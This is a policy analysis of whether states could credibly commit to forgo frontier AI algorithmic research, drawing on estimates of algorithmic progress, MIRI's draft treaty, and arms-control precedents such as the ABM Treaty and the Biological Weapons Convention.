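# Whether States Can Commit to Forgo Frontier AI Algorithmic Research

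## What a promise to forgo AI research would cover

Frontier AI algorithmic research is the search for better methods of building, training and running the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These systems also improve when their developers use more computing power, more data or better data. Proposals for international limits usually start with computing power, because it depends on chips that only a handful of factories make and that inspectors can count. A promise to limit research is more unusual because it restricts what people may try to find out, and much of that research happens on the same machines and in the same offices as work that nobody wants to stop.

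The case for considering such a limit depends on how much else is already public. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, a leading state's remaining advantages are its computing power and its companies' knowledge of how to build the next model.

### The basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one after another takes 99 additions. But the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), so multiplying 50 by 101 gives the same answer in one step. Much algorithmic research on AI similarly aims to get the same result with less computation.

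An AI model of the current type is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a fixed scheme for calculating with them, called the architecture. The architecture sets how many parts the model has and which of them connect, and it is chosen before training begins. The training method is the procedure that sets the numbers, including what material the model is trained on, in what order, and how its errors are corrected. Two models with the same architecture and the same amount of training can turn out very different if their training methods differ.

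Compute is computing power, which AI companies divide between products and experiments. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also modify the model, offer it to others and learn something from using it, but the parameters do not include the method the developer used to train it.

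### What a download gives a state

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best proprietary one. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a composite index of tests. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Other measures give longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months in early 2026 and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months that autumn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives a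 range of three to twelve months, depending on the capability. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The true lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than the gap between releases.

A state that downloads such a model gets both the finished product and its architecture, since nobody can run the model without knowing how to calculate with its numbers. As Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the state can modify the model and host it on its own machines. But it needs enough machines to do so. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, because demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity.

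Kimi K3 also shows what a company can withhold when it releases a model's weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and promises details of its architecture and training in a technical report. The company published that report with the weights. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it released parts of its infrastructure as well, including fast code for some of the model's heaviest calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale. This is generous by industry standards, but the company did not release the training data and described only how it had collected them, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes.

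Other developers hold back as much or more. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model for about $5,000, lists several widely used model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Their developers publish the weights and enough code to run the models, but not the exact training texts, the order in which they used them or the complete state of the training run, so an independent group cannot reconstruct what they did. *Puro-2B* uses the term "open-recipe" only for releases that make such reconstruction possible.

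One such release shows how much an ordinary download leaves out. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes six models that the team published together with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved intermediate states, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The largest model went through three stages:

- In pre-training it learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across some 15 trillion tokens of text. This stage takes most of the compute, so the team settled the main decisions beforehand in small-scale experiments.
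- In mid-training it continued on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with longer and longer documents.
- In post-training the team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a checking program scores the results. It then merged the five into one and trained that on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps.

Someone with only the final weights would have the result of those decisions but very little record of how the team reached them. But the team did publish that record, and the model is strong. Compared with four open-weight models from about the same date, it came first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work, though it was weaker on expert-level science. So a good recipe from some way behind the frontier is already public, and no promise can make it secret again. A leading state could still withhold,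 or stop producing, only the improvements its companies have made beyond that recipe and whatever they would have found next.

AI companies' spending suggests that finished models don't carry the knowledge needed to build better ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of these companies' compute spending goes to experiments. This holds even for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. Both can study what their rivals release, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though chips are scarce.

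Knowledge does leak to rivals, though. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Laboratories can also train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI guesses, on thin evidence, that this cuts the compute they need several times over. A research lead is therefore real but temporary. A state that stopped its research would keep most of the knowledge it already had, but would no longer produce the new knowledge it needs to stay ahead as rivals catch up.

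### What a state could give up

The narrowest promise is that a government will not run its own frontier research programme, for example in a military or national laboratory. The United States or China would give up little by promising this today, because companies build the leading models. A government could go further and end grants, contracts and subsidised computing time for the research. This would affect universities more than companies with private investors.

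A promise to forbid companies and universities to do the research demands much more of a state, because it needs domestic law and an authority to enforce it, and it would bind people who never agreed to it. It is also the only one of these promises that would cover most frontier work in the leading states. Universities matter here because a rule written only for companies would have missed, for example, the team that built the K2 models.

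A ban on publishing research is separate from a ban on doing it. A state could let research continue but keep the results secret, which would deprive its rivals of a source of ideas while its own work advanced. Such a rule would burden some states more than others. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, so a ban on publication would disrupt an established strategy in China even if no experiment stopped. Conversely, a state that ended its research but let its companies publish methods they had kept private would help everyone else build more capable systems.

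A promise not to share research abroad would, for some purposes, be a milder form of secrecy. It could stop engineers from advising a foreign laboratory, or a company from selling its training code to one. But a paper on the open internet is available everywhere, so without some limit on publication, the promise would cover only unpublished knowledge.

### The fullest existing proposal

In November 2025 four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if need be, while leaving existing AI in use. A coalition of states led by the United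 States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The draft puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, at about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The draft also limits research, because better algorithms would make these caps less effective. By the estimate it uses, the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The research limits cover every form of forgoing, since states may not "conduct, assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research or permit it in their territory, as MIRI's *Summary* puts it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

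They also call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they try to answer objections to it, including that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and give governments new powers over researchers. Others would rather build defences against dangerous uses, or pause only briefly and let AI systems do much of the safety research, than close a field of research for decades.

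### Pledges and treaties

The strength of a promise depends on who else makes it and what anyone can check. A state can make a unilateral pledge without negotiation, but it can also withdraw it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Raschka's more recent figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the time could now be shorter. Overtaking would be harder than catching up, however, because followers would no longer have a leader to copy or distill from and would have to find the next advance themselves. The pause might therefore slow the whole field by more than the gap between models implies, but nobody has measured this.

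Under a reciprocal pledge, each state stops its research on condition that the others do too. This removes the complaint that only the cautious state is put at a disadvantage. However, each state must still judge from its own intelligence whether the others have stopped, and the pledge does not bind countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, even a pact between the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, because the next closest developer would reach the frontier.

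A verified treaty adds agreed ways to check compliance. In the MIRI draft, these include inspections of chip facilities, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The draft also requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. But inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory is not doing prohibited research may also learn things its owners want to keep private.

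States can move through these arrangements in stages. MIRI sketches a path in which two governments first commit jointly not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each starts tracking its own chips and research. They then open secure channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance and take on voluntary commitments. They bind themselves to limits on training and research only after they have tested verification methods together.

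Any promise to forgo research has to meet four conditions. The parties must be able to define the research precisely enough that a laboratory director can tell whether next week's experiment is allowed. Outsiders must be able to observe whether the research is happening. The limit must be lawful in the states that adopt it, including those that protect academic freedom. And rivals must have reason to comply even when one suspects that a few months of secret work would put it ahead.

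## What algorithmic research adds and how much compute it needs

Before a government gives up algorithmic research, it needs to estimate the research's value, which is usually measured in compute. Suppose a laboratory needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a model to a certain score, and a year later, with better methods, it needs only a third as much for the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is the old compute divided by the new at equal performance, in this case 3. The laboratory could instead use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP again to train a better model, one that would have required 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the old methods.

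### How fast methods improve

Most proposals cite a historical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by their scores on the same few collections of text. A model's error in predicting the next token falls predictably as its parameters (N) and training text (D) increase. In simplified form, the error is A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>, where researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the data. The paper adds time to this formula by treating each year of progress as if N and D had each grown by a fixed percentage, even though their actual sizes stay the same. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates together give a growth rate for compute.

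This method gives a halving time of about 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given error, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The data are noisy, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Developers' use of compute rose about a millionfold in the same years, so compute contributed more. The paper separately estimated that the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models since 2017, gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress.

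Estimates from 2026 are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the earlier paper, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, his includes post-training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6 a year for modern models, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60.

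The spread is wide because nearly all these figures come from comparing models that companies released, often with only a guess at the compute behind them. Ho's 2024 method also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Ho accepts that dropping this assumption could change the result greatly, at the extreme making the growth rate nine times slower. Even figures that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months, two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

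### Why a cap on training weakens with time

The MIRI draft sets thresholds of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a ban and 10<sup>22</sup> for monitoring. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of r each year, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP will achieve what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today after ln 100 / ln r years. That is about 4.2 years at 3 times a year, two years at Ho's newer guess of 10 times, and about 25 years if limits on research cut the rate to 1.2 times. After that, a run below the monitoring threshold could produce a model that now requires the full legal limit, and a run at the legal limit could produce one that now requires 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

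Without limits on research, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and looking for smaller groups of chips. Barnett expects this to fail eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, and thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Barnett works at MIRI and has an interest in the conclusion, but the same arithmetic applies to any fixed cap.

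Estimating how much a ban would slow the research is much harder. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, because the people who continue might be the most able or work for a government.

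Some of the measured gain, such as the gain from distillation, would also weaken a cap less than the formula implies. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97 per cent of an older model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation mainly helps a developer match the capabilities of an existing larger model. If a cap stopped anyone from training larger models, distillation would reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities but do much less to create new ones.

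### Gains that appear only at scale

A more basic doubt is whether there is a steady yearly rate at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead of comparing old results. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicts that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main architecture before the transformer, but the measured figure was 7.9.

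They then trained both architectures at a series of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with size. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loose error target, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. A second change, which also mattered more at scale, corrected a rule that had led developers to put too much compute into larger models and too little into more training text. By 2023 this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted reduced it by a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 factors gives a total reduction of about 3,360 times. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiply.

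If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the growing benefits of two of them as companies bought more chips. The evidence for the largest numbers is thin, though. The biggest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the figure of 352 extends the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope of the trend would change that figure substantially. The experiments also did not vary the training data or include any method introduced after 2023.

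Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, fill part of the gap on data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on different combinations of text and recipe, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for each model. Over the six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. These models too were small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data helps small models more than large ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think that work on recipes was valuable mainly for keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

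The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a cap.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years until 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP does the work of 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All training, including data and post-training; best guess in 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.0 (6.6 to 1.2) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected changes in method, extended to the compute levels of 2023 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
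| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 10.2 |

The lower rows may be closer to what would happen under an agreement. A cap that stopped training runs from growing would also stop the gains that depend on growth, and it would make new methods that produce such gains harder to recognise. But the low figures leave out post-training, which has produced much recent progress. A negotiator who assumed ten years of protection based on experiments with small models would be taking a considerable risk.

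The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that research is worth less to a state with little compute than to a leader. They estimate that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from chips that doubled in performance every two years. But 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is tiny. A single H100, which peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would finish in 25 seconds at 40 per cent of that speed. A state with a thousand of them could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month. Such a state has little compute only in comparison with the leaders, and its disadvantage in research depends on whether the benefits of scale keep growing at sizes that no public experiment has tested. If they do, it would gain less from any new method than a leader does and would often have to wait for a leader to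 show which methods work, so it would give up less by promising to stop.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

The compute needed to find a new method is separate from the compute needed to benefit from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong open-weight models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the capacity of the hardware.

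Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking that the result was the same didn't require training a whole model. Such innovations can still need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, took almost no computation in total, but its developers tested it on equipment with the capacity of about 50 H100s. Among the other innovations, the size of the experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

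About half of the innovations would have been possible on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. About half would also have been possible under a separate limit on total operations, set at the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which Scher puts at around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Eight H100s at 40 per cent of peak perform 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so they reach 10<sup>21</sup> in less than four days. The MIRI draft leaves groups of up to 16 such chips unmonitored, so a small team could run experiments on the scale of a typical published innovation every few days without breaking the rules on chips. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of this size. With the full 16 chips, the team could also complete a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days. A model of that size is no threat to the agreement at present, but after four years of progress at the historical rate it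 would match one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today.

Barnett's count omits most failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, because papers seldom report them. It also omits post-training and anything companies kept secret. On the other hand, people who are short of chips use them more carefully, so the compute researchers used doesn't prove that they needed that much. If the trend continues, the median innovation that requires real computation will use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2028, which would occupy 16 chips for about five years. That would put most such research out of a small group's reach if the experiments grew out of necessity, but they may have grown partly because more chips were available.

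These results suggest that research takes little compute, which seems to conflict with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, which suggest that the important gains need scale. The history of the transformer shows how both can be true. All the experiments in the paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s would finish in three and a half hours. But someone who compared it with an LSTM only on very small models would have seen about an 8-fold gain, and could not have known that the gain would reach the hundreds at larger scales.

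Ideas also often do well in small tests and fail in large ones. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said this happens frequently. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones. Companies' budgets also suggest that small experiments are not enough. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how companies run experiments at several scales, produce artificial training data, and train whole models they never release, all before the final run.

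Limits on chips would therefore mainly make it hard to confirm that a method works at the frontier. People would still be fairly free to think of methods and try them on small models. A state could collect promising but untested ideas while an agreement lasted, then test them quickly if it withdrew. Only a limit on the research itself would prevent that, and it would have to cover work that needs no more equipment than a university department might own.

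### Whether compute limits the pace of research

A research ban adds more to chip controls if skilled people or AI systems can make up for missing compute, because a state with few chips and many good researchers could then keep advancing. If they cannot, chip controls already slow the research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can swap people for chips will do so, and σ measures how strongly:

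log (research compute per employee) = σ × log (wage / price of compute) + constant

Fitted to 27 yearly observations, this gave σ = 2.58, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest current models. Compute had become cheaper, but the largest training runs had grown so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the companies kept paying for them. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more of these large experiments.

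So the same data support opposite answers, depending on which experiments count. The data are also weak, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute that went to training. The exact fraction does not affect the estimates, but they could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time.

Tom Davidson is more optimistic about substituting research labour for compute in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a rapid loop in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI without new hardware. Sceptics had borrowed an elasticity of substitution from American manufacturing, σ = 0.7. Applied to AI research, it would mean that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make progress only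 about six times faster if compute stayed fixed. Davidson finds such a low ceiling implausible. In the factory data, the ratio of workers to machines changed by perhaps a factor of two, and the data show the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Good researchers can also design better experiments and stop failing ones early, and every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips.

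Davidson answers the argument about large experiments by pointing to the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run therefore fell, yet methods kept improving. This is a good reply if the measured improvement came from new discoveries. But the later experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of it came from using the transformer at ever larger scale, and that kind of progress would have continued with few new discoveries. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute would probably limit progress only in the later stages, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

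In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending at the leading companies. They calculate that holding compute fixed could cut the returns from extra researchers by a factor of three, even if compute never sets a hard limit. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. *TasteVal* (2026) offers some newer evidence that skill can replace compute. On tasks with a budget of 40 GPU-hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as human experts. That supports Davidson's view for small experiments but leaves open whether better judgement could replace a test on thousands of chips. For now, it would be unwise to design an agreement that works only if one side of this dispute is right.

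### How much of the leaders' advantage is method

The leading companies have better methods than most of their rivals and far more chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two advantages, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. The release date captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer captures whatever a company does better than others with the same compute.

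At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. From Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Methods mattered more among smaller models. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, which suggests that developers only partly control how well a training run turns out.

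On these figures, a leading state that kept its chips but gave up its research would lose fairly little at first. But the figures cover an earlier period. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 and relied on outside estimates of compute for several of the largest proprietary models, though their main results held without those proprietary models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. No public study has yet made the same division for the models of late 2026.

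A rough comparison suggests that compute alone does not determine how far a company trails the leaders today. GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), lags by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Zhipu spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute and the same methods would trail by about 17 months. Zhipu's actual lag is less than half that. It probably made up the difference through efficient training, good data, borrowed ideas and distillation, though outsiders can't say in what proportions. Spending on compute is also only a loose guide to the size of a training run.

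The compute gap may be widening. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI also points out that companies with a lot of compute can copy what smaller ones discover, especially when the smaller companies publish their models. A leader that stopped its own research but kept its chips could therefore continue to apply other companies' new methods at a larger scale than they could, as long as they kept publishing their research. A treaty that bound everyone would end that supply of new methods.

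Data work further complicates the bargain. In Patel and Han's experiments, most of the gain came from better selection and cleaning of text, which companies do every day and may not consider research. An agreement that banned new architectures and training procedures but not this work would have missed most of that gain.

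## Where weapons agreements drew the line around research

An agreement that limits only large computers leaves much of the research into new AI methods unrestricted. Negotiators of weapons treaties faced a similar problem, since early work on a weapon often looks like ordinary science. They mostly left research alone and banned a later step, such as producing the weapon, testing it outdoors or setting it off. Two provisions also restricted design work, one in American law and one in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and each lasted about ten years.

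### Bans that depend on purpose

Article I sets out the main prohibitions in both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and neither version contains the word "research", although secondary accounts sometimes describe the conventions as bans on weapons research. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them.

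The drafters had considered going further. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* recounts that a British draft of July 1969 would have committed states "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents. An earlier British paper proposed that such research be open to international investigation and, as far as security and trade secrets allowed, to the public. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text dropped the word "research". The research ban in the MIRI draft treaty on AI is close to the British clause.

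Without that clause, the purpose of work on a dangerous microbe largely determines whether the work is lawful. In November 1969 the United States confined its own programme to defence but still allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents, so that it would know what to defend against. According to a government study behind the decision, even a purely defensive programme needed some offensive work, while an offensive programme would concentrate on mass production and on turning agents into usable weapons.

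The international lawyer Richard Falk complained in 1984 that only intent separated offensive research from defensive research, and that this invited abuse. Tom Dashiell, who helped run the American biodefence programme, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. Without a better definition, accusations are hard to settle. In 2002 an American official accused Cuba of a limited offensive "research and development effort" in biological warfare. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, then explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research. *Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* points out that the same is probably true of every country in Europe.

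The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and using the weapons. It mentions research mainly as a permitted purpose, alongside medicine, industry and agriculture. It also limits quantities of the most dangerous chemicals. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine without declaring it, but making more requires declarations and inspections. The exemption resembles the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored chips, but unlike a fixed quantity of nerve agent, the same 16 chips can do more each year as methods improve.

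Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and the treaty affirms their right to research nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not define when manufacture begins. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that manufacture would include building a prototype bomb or making parts useful only in a bomb. He also treated evidence of purpose as important. It remained unclear whether a design on paper counted as manufacture, and the treaty's required inspections track uranium and plutonium, which a designer does not need.

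### Missile defence and the first visible test

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, because each side expected a nationwide defence to provoke the other into building more missiles. The treaty allowed a few fixed, land-based sites, but Article V forbade the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A state could deploy such systems quickly once it had produced them, so a ban on deployment alone would have given the other side little warning.

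The ABM Treaty does not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in July 1972 that the ban began when a prototype or a breadboard model (a rough working version of a device) moved from the laboratory to field testing. One important reason was that satellites and other national means of observation could not verify laboratory work. Smith also said exchanges with the Soviet delegation had shown that it used the same definition. Bunn (1990) is more cautious, writing in *Foundations for the Future: The ABM Treaty and National Security* that Soviet negotiators accepted the American definition implicitly and that neither side sought a formal agreement on it.

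The line worked because turning a successful test into a useful defence took a long time. As Bunn explains, the negotiators designed the treaty so that building a nationwide system would require several years of observable activity. The large radars that guided interceptors took years to build and were easy to see. Each side could therefore tolerate some ignorance about the other's laboratories.

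In 1983 President Reagan called for the programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which studied lasers, interceptors and other weapons that might destroy missiles from space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. Supporters and opponents of this "broad" reading agreed that the treaty did not restrict research and that, unless amended, it barred deployment of such systems. They disagreed about the steps in between, such as building a laser weapon and testing it in orbit.

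*The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) shows that the dispute was over a few words in Article II. The article defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated this list as part of the definition. On this reading, a space laser was not an ABM system, so Article V did not apply to it. Only Agreed Statement D, an understanding attached to the treaty, limited it, by requiring talks before anyone deployed systems based on "other physical principles".

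Harbour replies that "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were complete, and that Statement D calls such future devices "ABM systems". The negotiating record is less clear. In September 1971 Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet negotiator on Article V, agreed that the Soviet wording covered "any type of present or future components", but his delegation kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour concludes that the objections concerned fixed systems and that the narrow reading is much better supported. All but one of the main American negotiators also favored the narrow reading.

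The outcome depended partly on domestic politics. After protests from Congress and from allies, the administration said that the broad reading was justified but that it would keep to the narrow one. Congress made clear that it would not fund tests outside the narrow reading in fiscal years 1987 and 1988. In May 1988 the Senate also approved another missile treaty on condition that no later president reinterpret it in a way that contradicted what officials had told the Senate. The 1972 statements by Smith and others mattered because Congress controlled the money and treated such explanations as binding.

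### Moscow's attempt to include research

The Soviet Union tried to move the line back to include laboratory research. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) reports that Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on developing space weapons, "including scientific research", when talks opened in March 1985. Andrei Gromyko, then Soviet foreign minister, admitted that nobody could easily check whether scientists were preparing papers inside a laboratory. The negotiators tried to separate basic and exploratory research from "purposeful" research, meaning work under military contracts to create a particular weapon.

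By the spring of 1986 the Soviets had dropped the word "research" because, according to the CIA, it lacked political credibility in the West. They proposed instead to ban building mockups and test models of space-based defences, both inside and outside laboratories, and offered to open the laboratories to inspection. This covered much the same work as before. The terms also meant different things in the two countries. Soviet engineers built mockups after the government had approved a weapon for full-scale development, while American engineers often built them earlier, to help choose a design. The ban would therefore have stopped an American programme at an earlier stage than a Soviet one.

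At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986), Gorbachev insisted that SDI testing stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan answered that research sometimes has to go outside the laboratory, and asked whether Gorbachev would turn down a historic opportunity "for the sake of one word". Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

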